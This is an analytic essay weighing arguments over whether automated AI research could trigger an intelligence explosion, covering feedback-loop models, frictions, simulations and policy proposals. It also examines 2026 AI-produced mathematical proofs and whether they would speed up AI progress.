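The arguments so far rely on analogies with fishing, factories and chess. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) tries to estimate the strength of the self-improvement loop itself. He concludes that it would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" just to sustain itself, let alone run away. He still expects AI to progress incredibly fast by the standards of almost anything else.

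He draws on benchmark scores, METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and data from OpenAI. As Smith summarises the case, OpenAI's data show AI automating only short chunks of the research process. Because of diminishing returns, each increase in AI's ability then speeds up research by less than the last, and faster progress takes exponentially more compute and money.

For the strength of the loop, Naam points to the model by Cunningham and colleagues. In that model, progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs if the following product is greater than one:

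$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term is the return to research, which is much the same as r. It is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have both been tripling every year, which makes the term equal to one. The last term is how much capability responds to better algorithms. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and get a value of about 6.5. This means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

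That leaves the middle term, which is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. If the return to research is one, effort has to double each time efficiency doubles, or progress will slow. So 4.5 extra points on the index have to double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15 per cent per point. One point is about the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

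Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence about this term, so they make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported an uplift of about four times. Over 16 points, that is 9 per cent per point, compounded, which is below the threshold but not by much.

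This is a far smaller gap than Naam's. The difference could come down to the figure for uplift, as the same arithmetic shows when we put in other values:

| Uplift over the 16 points | Gain per point | How much stronger the loop would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 7 times |
| 2 times | 4% | 3.5 times |
| 4 times | 9% | 1.8 times |
| 12 times | 15% | Already self-sustaining |

In this calculation, Naam's range corresponds to an uplift of about 1.3 to 1.6. That guess is plausible. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and Cunningham and colleagues think Anthropic's figure is very likely too high. They also point out that labour is only one part of research. Making researchers four times as productive doesn't multiply total research effort by four if the experiments still need the same chips.

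The first term is also uncertain, because the assumption that algorithmic efficiency triples each year comes from a 2024 estimate for pretraining alone. Cunningham and colleagues list a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process of developing a model. If we change only that number, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent per point, and a fourfold uplift would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. However, research effort may be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would make the threshold higher. OpenAI says the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. The answer changes from no to yes within the range of published estimates, so it seems too early to rely on it much.

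Two of the model's authors similarly describe its calibration as very loose and a first draft in a note for METR, and they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. The model's 9 per cent is also an average over a period in which AI became more useful to researchers, so the gain from the latest point may well be larger than from the first.

Naam also argued in September that there was no sign of progress accelerating. But Salvaggio reports a later METR estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they previously would have in two. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas hold a more cautious version of Naam's view. According to Smith, they accept that progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has required more research spending and that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. We would expect both if companies increased their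 spending faster than the problems got harder. This suggests that progress would slow if spending stopped growing, unless AI's own contribution made up the difference.

Naam notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and says he could be doing the same. Better data or a breakthrough could change his mind. A careful measurement of uplift inside an AI company would probably be the most useful data, because his conclusion depends heavily on the uplift figure.

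### Gains lost at each turn of the loop

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks a calculation with a few smooth terms misses much of what slows research down in practice. In *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), he says a runaway loop has to be closed, so that models can keep producing better models. Each model also has to bring a bigger improvement than the last, and the loop has to keep running without losing efficiency. He expects friction to break all three conditions, and thinks progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

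The first source of friction is the narrow range of research that AI can automate. Agents can already work by themselves on lowering a model's test loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. But a lower loss doesn't guarantee that people will find the model more useful. Lambert says that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in post-training lies in getting the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. Agents that are good at improving one measure may not be good at combining many ideas that affect many measures at once, as the best researchers do.

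Lambert remembers similar excitement during his PhD about AutoML, a field that tried to automate the search for better model designs, but it never changed his job. He accepts that today's agents can do far more than AutoML could, so the precedent is a bit weak. Cunningham and colleagues also mention how narrow progress could become broad. A system optimized only for its benchmark score might discover a method of learning from much less data, which would help with nearly everything.

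The second source of friction is that extra agents add less and less. Lambert describes a researcher who gets a lot more done with three or four agents. Some people can get value out of thirty or forty, but hardly anyone could think of three or four hundred worthwhile tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to try similar solutions. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, also doubts that huge numbers of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains.

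In Lambert's example, though, the researcher is the bottleneck. If an AI system could choose tasks as well as a good researcher can, it could easily choose three hundred a day. Lambert says the models will soon run into the same problem, but his only real argument for this is the point about similar solutions. That is a good point, and people could test it by checking how quickly a group of agents starts to repeat itself as it grows.

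Lambert's third source of friction is organizational politics. However good the models get, he expects people to keep control of billions of dollars' worth of compute and to disagree about which projects should get it. He admits this isn't a substantial friction by itself. It could matter more in a takeoff of a few months, because a committee that took three weeks to approve a training run would use up a good part of the available time.

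None of these frictions has to stop the loop. Suppose that a new model would double a company's research output if nothing went wrong, and that friction wastes 30 per cent of the result. Output still grows by a factor of 1.4 with each new model, and the growth compounds. Progress becomes linear only if the share lost rises as the company adds more AI. Lambert believes it does, and says that more compute and more agents bring more loss and repetition. This part of his argument most needs numbers, but the essay gives none.

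The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan cites related evidence from software engineering, where many companies now have AI write nearly all of their code but ship products only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are any better off. He expects that in research, too, AI will take over whatever people can specify as a task, leaving them the work in between, which is hard to specify but still essential. He says the precedent is no guarantee. Research may well speed up more than product development has, because a laboratory can often find out within days whether an algorithm is more efficient, while an ordinary software company has to wait for customers to want something new.

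In *Where I stand on RSI*, written six months after his essay, Lambert (2026) held to the same three points but allowed for a larger speed-up. He now accepts that designing and running experiments could soon go ten times faster, but he doesn't think coming up with hypotheses or building intuition will. He expects understanding to become the main bottleneck, because people will get only slightly better at it however good their tools are. Researchers he takes seriously disagree about how soon AI will make them ten times as productive overall. John Schulman guesses about two years, and Charlie O'Neill guesses five to ten. Lambert says a foundational breakthrough by AI that took imagination would change his mind. Thousands of agents working hard on measurable problems wouldn't, since he already expects that.

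## The view that automated research can outrun diminishing returns

Many people who expect an intelligence explosion agree with Thorstad that ideas get harder to find. They think the automated research workforce would grow faster than the difficulty, because each software improvement would also add to the workforce looking for the next one. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out this argument in a March 2025 Forethought report on whether automating AI research would cause a software intelligence explosion.

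### A workforce of millions

Eth and Davidson's first premise is that full automation would add an enormous number of researchers almost at once. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained a model can use the same chips to run a huge number of copies. Eth and Davidson estimated that the chips needed to train a leading model in early 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years.

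A later estimate uses tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) put OpenAI's capacity at around 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a working day. Dividing the daily capacity by the tokens per run gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about ten times in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of human researchers that the leading companies employ.

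Both estimates assume that an AI as good as an expert costs about as much to run as current models do. But Eth and Davidson point out that the first system to match human researchers might need thousands of seconds of thinking to do what an expert does in one, in which case 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. They expect the cost to fall quickly after that, which seems likely given how fast it has fallen so far.

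*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar argument from growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year worldwide, while AI systems' total cognitive labour grows more than 500 times faster than people's. But much of that growth comes from new chips, so it is weak evidence about how fast AI labour would grow on fixed hardware.

The second premise is that software has improved faster than the effort put into it. Eth and Davidson collected measurements showing that algorithms doubled in efficiency in about 16 months in image recognition, 8 months in language models and 4 months in programs that play Go. They settled on six months for language models, to allow for improvements in post-training. For algorithms in general, they made what they warn is a very rough comparison between a typical efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year and growth of about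 7 per cent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

They use a toy model to show why the comparison matters. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If it takes six, they need three months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up as long as the work needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two, which means r is above one.

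Software must have limits, so r has to fall eventually. But Eth and Davidson see no good reason for it to fall just after AI matches human researchers, since people are presumably the first species clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible. Their argument also implies that automating research early is more likely to cause an explosion than automating it late, because more easy improvements will be left for AI to find.

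### Their answers on compute and training time

The past measurements come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so that growth may have produced some of the progress credited to researchers. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, and that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. A huge workforce could also design each experiment more carefully and stop it as soon as the answer was clear.

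They don't think this removes the problem. Allowing for fixed chips, they lower their best guess for r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2. This is a big concession, because progress would fade fairly quickly if r were 0.5.

Eth and Davidson are more confident about training time. Suppose training takes two months and algorithms become 30 times more efficient. The company could use a factor of three to cut the run to about three weeks, and the remaining factor of ten to make the model more capable. Companies would choose shorter runs if every model were soon out of date. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion without preventing it. Ord's limit on growth towards infinity is a problem only for the most extreme scenarios, because squeezing a few years of progress into one year takes much less growth than that.

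### The simulation

Eth and Davidson argued that progress could accelerate, but they didn't estimate how far it would go. Davidson and a new co-author, Houlden, tried to estimate this five months later in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation starts on the day a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900, while the stock of chips stays the same. They also assume that nobody pauses the work to understand the results, check that the AI is safe or get legal advice, so the simulation leaves out the committees Lambert describes.

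The core of the model is a rule for how long each doubling of software takes:

$$T_{\text{next}} = T \times 2^{\,p\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)}$$

Here $T$ is the length of the previous doubling, and $p$ measures how much adding parallel researchers speeds up progress. At the middle value of 0.3, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 23 per cent. If $r$ is above one, the exponent is negative and each doubling is shorter than the last. After every doubling, the model lowers $r$ by a fixed amount, chosen so that $r$ reaches zero when the software can't get any better.

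Davidson and Houlden gave a range to each of the three main parameters:

| Parameter | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Davidson and Houlden based their estimate of the initial speed-up partly on a survey of five AI researchers, who thought that a workforce like this would make overall AI progress between 2 and 20 times faster, with an average of 5. If software accounts for half of progress, that average implies that software progress would be 10 times faster. When the researchers judged each source of speed-up separately, their answers implied 28 times, and a simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose 8 as their middle value to be cautious.

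They began their estimate of r with 1.4, the value measured for image recognition. They raised it because better training also makes AI more capable and because the measurement leaves out post-training. Then they lowered it because the chips are fixed and researchers will already have found many of the easy improvements. This gave 1.2, and they allowed for a factor of three in each direction.

Davidson and Houlden estimated the distance to the limits by comparing AI with people. A person's brain does perhaps 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime of learning. They supposed that training the first AI able to automate research would take 10²⁸, so matching human learning would be a ten-thousandfold gain. They then guessed how much better than a brain a machine could learn. It could study far more material than a person has time for, all of it relevant and well presented, and its learning algorithm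 wouldn't have a brain's physical constraints. In total they allowed for between six and sixteen tenfold gains. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they counted each gain as a year of progress.

They ran the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges. The chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year was about 60 per cent, and the chance of fitting in more than ten years was about 20 per cent. For comparison, it took three years to get from GPT-2, which could barely write coherently, to ChatGPT. The results hardly changed when they made the model use part of each gain to shorten training runs. In a version where AI takes over research gradually, the chance of ten years of progress in one rose to 32 per cent, but that version also used more generous values for r and for the limits.

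### How much the result depends on guesses

The assumption that matters most is the initial speed-up. Software normally supplies only half of progress, so it would have to improve six times as fast to produce three years of progress in one year on its own. The simulation draws the initial speed-up from a range of 2 to 32, in which every doubling is equally likely, so about 60 per cent of draws are above 6. We would therefore get nearly the same answer if progress jumped once and then stayed at its new speed. The table shows the same comparison for the other results.

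| | Simulation | One jump, then constant speed |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 years of progress in 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| More than 10 years in 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| More than 3 years in 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| More than 10 years in 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a year, the runs that accelerate and the runs that fade roughly cancel out. The feedback loop substantially changes only the chance of an extremely fast burst. The 60 per cent figure mostly reflects how big Davidson and Houlden expect the initial jump to be, which they estimated from a few researchers' guesses and some simple models.

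Critics objected that the simulation looks much more rigorous than its inputs are. For example, Davidson and Houlden guess that fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm could make it 3 to 30 times more efficient, but they give no reason why it couldn't be 300 or 3 million times.

Davidson accepted that the distance to the limits was especially speculative and that its range should perhaps be much wider. When he allowed for up to sixteen tenfold gains beyond the brain instead of ten, the chance of ten years of progress in one rose by about ten percentage points, while the chance of three years of progress in one hardly changed. He defended the simulation by arguing that the model is only a few lines long and that anyone who disagrees with a number can change it and see the result. The paper also describes the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and says "we don't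 put much faith in the specific numbers".

This is a good defence of using a model, but it doesn't make the probabilities any better supported, because running a guess through a simulation thousands of times only shows what the guess implies. The simulation is most useful for showing what a person has to believe to expect a given speed. Thirty years of progress in one year, for instance, would need either thirty successive tenfold gains in efficiency or a completely new kind of AI.

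### Many copies in place of genius

The simulation doesn't require any of the AI researchers to be a genius, since each is only as capable as the person it replaces. People who hold this view think a company could make up for a lack of rare insight in several other ways.

Automated research might outrun diminishing returns through sheer numbers, because even a small chance of a good idea adds up over millions of attempts. In Davidson and Houlden's economic model, 30 times as many researchers make software progress only 2.8 times faster, because they get in one another's way and have to share the same chips. The model therefore already accounts, to some extent, for Lambert's point that copies tend to try similar solutions.

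In the same model, making every researcher think 30 times as fast speeds up progress 5.5 times, about twice as much as having 30 times as many researchers. An AI at that speed could do ten years of thinking in four months. If some insights come only to people who have worked on a problem for a decade, such an AI is a much better substitute for those people than a crowd of beginners.

Trial and error can also replace good judgement. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents can quickly test changes to their own methods and see which ones speed up their progress. A researcher who can try a thousand ideas doesn't need to know in advance which one is best. This works well for experiments that need little compute, such as changes to the tools around a model, but much less well for ideas that need a large training run to test. If the number of chips were fixed, good judgement about what to test would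 become more valuable.

The last substitute is breadth of knowledge. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that by early 2023 the best models already had more general knowledge than any living person. Such a system could connect a result in statistics with a problem in chip design that no statistician has heard of. But those models did little better than chance on difficult science questions, so broad knowledge isn't enough without the ability to reason about it.

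Chan and colleagues admit that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. They count this as a reason to expect a stronger feedback loop, because making the AI cleverer would then add more to research than a simple count of researchers suggests. This is true if each round of self-improvement makes AI better at having ideas, but if it only makes AI better at tasks with checkable answers, the same point supports the sceptics.

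### The case put to governments

The paper by Chan and colleagues presents the argument to policymakers. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper shows that their argument has gained support but isn't an independent check on it.

Its most striking projection is that the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half if r stays at its central estimates after full automation and nothing else gets in the way. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. This calculation starts at today's pace, so all of the acceleration comes from the feedback loop, whereas Davidson and Houlden start with a large jump.

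The year and a half depends on the very optimistic assumption that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times faster. According to Ord, models of this kind usually assume that twice as many researchers achieve less than twice as much, because they duplicate work and have trouble coordinating. With the same r but Davidson and Houlden's middle value for $p$, which also allows for limited compute, the tenfold rise takes about six years. So an r above one, even if it lasts, doesn't by itself make a takeoff sudden.

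Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed and the evidence on hard-to-automate tasks indirect, and say there is no direct evidence on whether slow processes such as training runs would hold progress back. They also list data as a possible bottleneck, because the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. A shortage of data may slow AI research less than it would slow biology, because agents can produce their own data by running experiments on a computer.

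Much of this caution is missing from GovAI's short summary for policymakers, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026). In it, GovAI tells heads of government that the feedback loop could overcome frictions "such as diminishing returns to research labor and hard-to-automate tasks", without mentioning compute or training time, the two frictions that critics of a software-only explosion would probably raise first.

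GovAI asks governments to find out how far companies have automated their research, to develop ways of controlling the pace, and to prepare for the consequences. The proposals include placing auditors inside AI companies, setting a speed limit on the growth of capabilities and writing emergency plans. Companies would also have to report how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Those figures would help settle whether automated research can outrun diminishing returns, because outsiders can't estimate r well without them. Governments could adopt these measures without being sure that an explosion is coming. Chan and colleagues say only that one is possible, and that it may be too late to act once it begins.

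### If progress never accelerates

A weaker claim is easier to defend. Even if r is below one, full automation could make AI progress perhaps two to three times faster. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator*, which credits the general point to Ryan Greenblatt, drops the assumption of fixed chips and lets computing power keep growing at a steady exponential rate. Progress speeds up partly because the supply of researchers grows faster after automation. A human workforce grows only as fast as companies can hire, whereas new chips and better software both add AI researchers.

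Suppose, using invented numbers, that human research effort doubles every year and r is one half, so software efficiency doubles every two years. After automation, the number of chips running AI researchers also doubles every year. Better software now lets each chip run more researchers, who improve the software further, until software efficiency is doubling every year. Progress is then twice as fast as before, and it stays at that speed. If r were two-thirds, progress would become three times as fast as before. The speed-up would be larger if the supply of chips grew faster than the human workforce had.

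Even with fixed chips and an r below one, progress could be fast for a while. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling after automation takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, but software still becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. They think this is roughly as fast as AI improves now with the help of new chips. So if a government froze the supply of chips on the day AI took over AI research, AI could still improve at the current rate for about another year.

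## Can AI make mathematical breakthroughs, and would they improve AI?

In Forethought's growth models, enough research produces better algorithms. But if the next algorithms depend on mathematics that nobody has yet, millions of AI researchers could all be stuck at the same point unless they can produce that mathematics too.

Until recently, experts thought AI was a long way from mathematics of that depth. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* recounts the mathematician Terence Tao's views on the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open question about prime numbers. In March 2026, Tao thought that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. In October, five weeks before the proof appeared, he still considered the problem beyond current AI and guessed that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

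Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus did no better. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that their expected date was still in the 2040s in July and around 2035 just before the announcement. He adds that many of them rarely update their numbers, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier.

The proof was part of a run of results. In May, AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids in September and released hundreds of further solutions in October, as De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. Five of the largest results came within the next six weeks:

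| Problem | Released in 2026 | AI from | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of pure quantum Yang–Mills theory | 26 October | OpenAI | The theory is well defined in four dimensions |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Anthropic | True |
| VP versus VNP | 23 November | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | The two classes differ |
| Invariant subspace problem | 2 December | Anthropic | No, there is a counterexample |
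| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | 4 December | OpenAI | False |

Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used it for decades without a proof that its equations define a consistent theory in four dimensions. OpenAI's proof settles half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. The other half, known as the mass gap, was still open in late November.

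The invariant subspace problem is about operators, which move the points of a space in a regular way. A rotation of ordinary space, for example, leaves its axis in place. The problem is whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space similarly maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* that Claude's paper, which builds an operator with no such subspace, is five pages long.

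The last result is about shapes that can be matched to the four-dimensional sphere if stretching and creasing are allowed, but can't be matched to it smoothly. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is that no such shapes exist. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), an internal OpenAI model constructed some.

### The idea behind the Riemann proof

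The Riemann hypothesis concerns the function

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots$$

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers $s$ where the sum itself doesn't converge. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann suggested that all of its zeros have real part ½, apart from some obvious ones at the negative even numbers. The zeros control how far the primes stray from their expected number. For example, the standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below a million, and there are 78,498. The hypothesis guarantees that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number we have counted up to, which for a million is 1,000.

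Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, started from a simpler setting in which polynomials replace whole numbers. André Weil proved the corresponding hypothesis there around 1940, and Sergei Stepanov later found an easier argument. In its simplest form, Stepanov's method is to build a polynomial with a zero repeated $m$ times at each of the $N$ points he wants to count. A polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ zeros, counting repeats, so $mN \le D$. This gives the limit $N \le D/m$, which is tighter for larger $m$ for a given $D$.

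Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero, because detecting a repeated zero requires differentiation, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. The new idea was to get the same effect from theta lifts, an established technique for turning one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a chain substitutes for one more repeat. Alpöge's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, credits Claude with suggesting a chain of about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts when the primes run up to $X$, or about a thousand lifts for primes up to a million.

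The proof then traps one quantity between two limits. Let $V$ measure the size of a family of these lifted functions, $m$ the number of lifts, and $R$ how far the primes stray in one direction. Without its technical corrections, the argument is

$$h - E_1 \;\le\; V \;\le\; h - mR + E_2$$

where $h$ is an enormous term and $E_1$ and $E_2$ are errors. The lower limit is a many-dimensional version of the fact that a whole number other than zero is at least 1 in size. Since $h$ appears on both sides it cancels, so nobody has to calculate it, and what remains is $mR \le E_1 + E_2$. A longer chain raises the gain $mR$ in proportion to $m$, but the errors grow with the square of $m$. A chain of about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts balances the two, and this gives the square-root limit on the primes.

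People had already developed most of the mathematical tools used in the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, a guide to the argument, locates the difficulty in the arithmetic estimate, which uses Galois representations and several other large theories from modern number theory. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the proof contains basically everything his field had produced in fifty years. The proof also built on earlier work by AI. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with a related result from OpenAI and ends on 16 November.

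He also chose the analogy with Stepanov and steered Claude towards the right setting, but says that Claude far outpaced him near the end. It is hard to judge from one case how much his guidance mattered, and he had been preparing for this problem since he was a student.

### How a day was enough to check it

Alpöge released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language for proofs, and a small program called the kernel can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

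One worry with such a proof is that the computer might have checked the wrong thing. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day by the Lean and Mathlib communities, addresses this. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof, including two that have themselves been proved unable to accept a false one.

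This is much more checking than most published mathematics gets. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, a history of how mathematicians decide that a proof is correct, Fukui (2026) notes that the referees for a proof of the Kepler conjecture gave up after years of work and said they were 99 per cent certain of it. Fukui, a psychiatrist, also describes his own attempt to solve a famous problem about magic squares. A reviewer advised him to write his proof in Lean, and doing so exposed a claim his manuscript had never proved.

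The Riemann proof has also become shorter quickly. Fukui reports that a rewrite on 25 November took 112,827 lines, about 150 times fewer than the original. In early December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation for people to read, although it leaves the central arithmetic bound for others to explain.

### VP ≠ VNP, with hardly any human help

The second example matters more for computing. It compares two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, they are

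$$\det = ad - bc \qquad\qquad \text{perm} = ad + bc$$

For a 20 × 20 table, the determinant and the permanent are each the sum of about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ products. They differ only in that half of the determinant's products have a minus sign. The minus signs allow shortcuts, so a computer can find the determinant with fewer than 3,000 multiplications and divisions. The best general methods known for the permanent need more than ten million operations.

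In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut. Roughly speaking, the class VP contains the polynomials that can be computed with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications. For an $m \times m$ table, that means a number that stays below some fixed power of $m$, such as $m^3$ or $m^{10}$. The class VNP includes the permanent and appears to be larger than VP. If the two classes differ, the number of operations needed to compute the permanent eventually exceeds every such power as $m$ grows.

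For more than forty years, the best proven lower bound for computing the permanent was on the order of $m^2 \log m$ operations, barely more than it takes to read a table with $m^2$ entries, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Anthropic's paper raised the bound directly above every fixed power of $m$. It is 70 pages long and comes with about 73,000 lines of Lean, Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. OpenAI published its own proof less than four hours later, with about 440,000 lines. The two proofs share some ideas but differ at several key points.

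Anthropic's paper lists Claude as its only author. An internal model found the argument, wrote the paper and translated the proof into Lean, while Anthropic's researchers helped to improve the presentation. People had supplied the question, the definitions and the earlier techniques, but they don't seem to have supplied the plan for the proof. That makes this result harder to attribute to human help than the Riemann proof, which a sceptic might put down to Alpöge's guidance.

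### New ideas, or old ones in new combinations

Zador writes that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the Riemann proof needed no new kind of mathematics. He compares it to how the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, by searching further than a person could. Every theorem follows from the axioms, so proving one means finding a path through a vast tree of possible arguments, and an AI trained on all of mathematics can search very widely.

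Zador mapped five Lean proofs onto 35 fields of mathematics to see how widely each one ranged. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29 per cent of the links between its steps joined two different fields. This fits what mathematicians have told him about AI's proofs. But he compared only two AI proofs with three human ones, and a program assigned the steps to fields mostly by file name. Zador, who is not a mathematician, warns readers about this.

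The comparison with Deep Blue is a bit misleading, because every human proof is also a path from the axioms. The tree is far too large to search without a good sense of which branches are promising, and that sense is much of what people mean by mathematical insight. Length isn't a full explanation either, since the invariant subspace paper is only five pages long. When Tao made his prediction in March, he also allowed for a new connection between known areas, and the chain of theta lifts looks like one.

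Opinions of the VP ≠ VNP proof lean more towards calling it novel. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) relays researchers' comments to New Scientist. Tom Gur of Cambridge thought the work went far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques. Varun Kanade of Oxford pointed out that the classic P versus NP problem will still need new methods.

The Yang–Mills dispute is about credit. The committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, but *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which it rests. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement had set off a similar argument, described in *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026). Such complaints are some evidence that AI often finishes what people started, but they don't show that finishing was easy, since the people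 who knew the earlier work best hadn't managed it.

Another complaint is that the proofs teach nobody anything. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard as saying of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede go further and want to reserve the word "proof" for arguments that people can share and understand.

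Human understanding may be the right standard for mathematics, but it matters less for self-improving AI. A training method can improve a model even if nobody understands why it works, and developers already rely on many such methods. Cohn (2026) makes a better version of the complaint in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, arguing that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. A company could have a theorem that would improve its models and never notice the connection. But an AI system that understood both the theorem and the training code might notice it, so this is mainly a problem while people choose the questions.

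### AlphaEvolve's record and its faster kernel

None of the five results is a method for training models. VP ≠ VNP rules out a fast calculation, and the results on subspaces and spheres are counterexamples. The Riemann proof guarantees that a fast 1970s test for prime numbers always gives the right answer. But computers have long used a randomised version of that test, which is almost never wrong, so the proof makes testing hardly any faster.

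AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, produced both a mathematical record and an improvement to AI, so it allows a more direct comparison. It uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, scores each new version automatically, and bases further proposals on the versions that score best. It can work on any problem whose solutions a computer can score.

The mathematical record was for multiplying two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 tables with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying his method twice multiplies 4 × 4 tables in 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48.

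Since training consists largely of such multiplications, this sounds like just the kind of mathematics that would help. If a program splits a 4,096 × 4,096 table into quarters of quarters and applies the new method at all six levels, it saves about 12 per cent of the multiplications compared with Strassen's:

$$\left(\frac{48}{49}\right)^6 \approx 0.88$$

But the record did little or nothing for Gemini, though it is a real advance in mathematics. AI chips have circuits built for the ordinary method, and methods like Strassen's need extra additions and move more data. Language models also don't use complex numbers, and multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three multiplications of real numbers.

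The improvement to AI was much more mundane. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. To multiply large tables of numbers, the kernel has to split them into tiles that fit in the chip's fast memory, and the best way to split them depends on the tables' shape. AlphaEvolve found better rules for choosing the tiles, which made the kernel 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's total training time by about 1 per cent.

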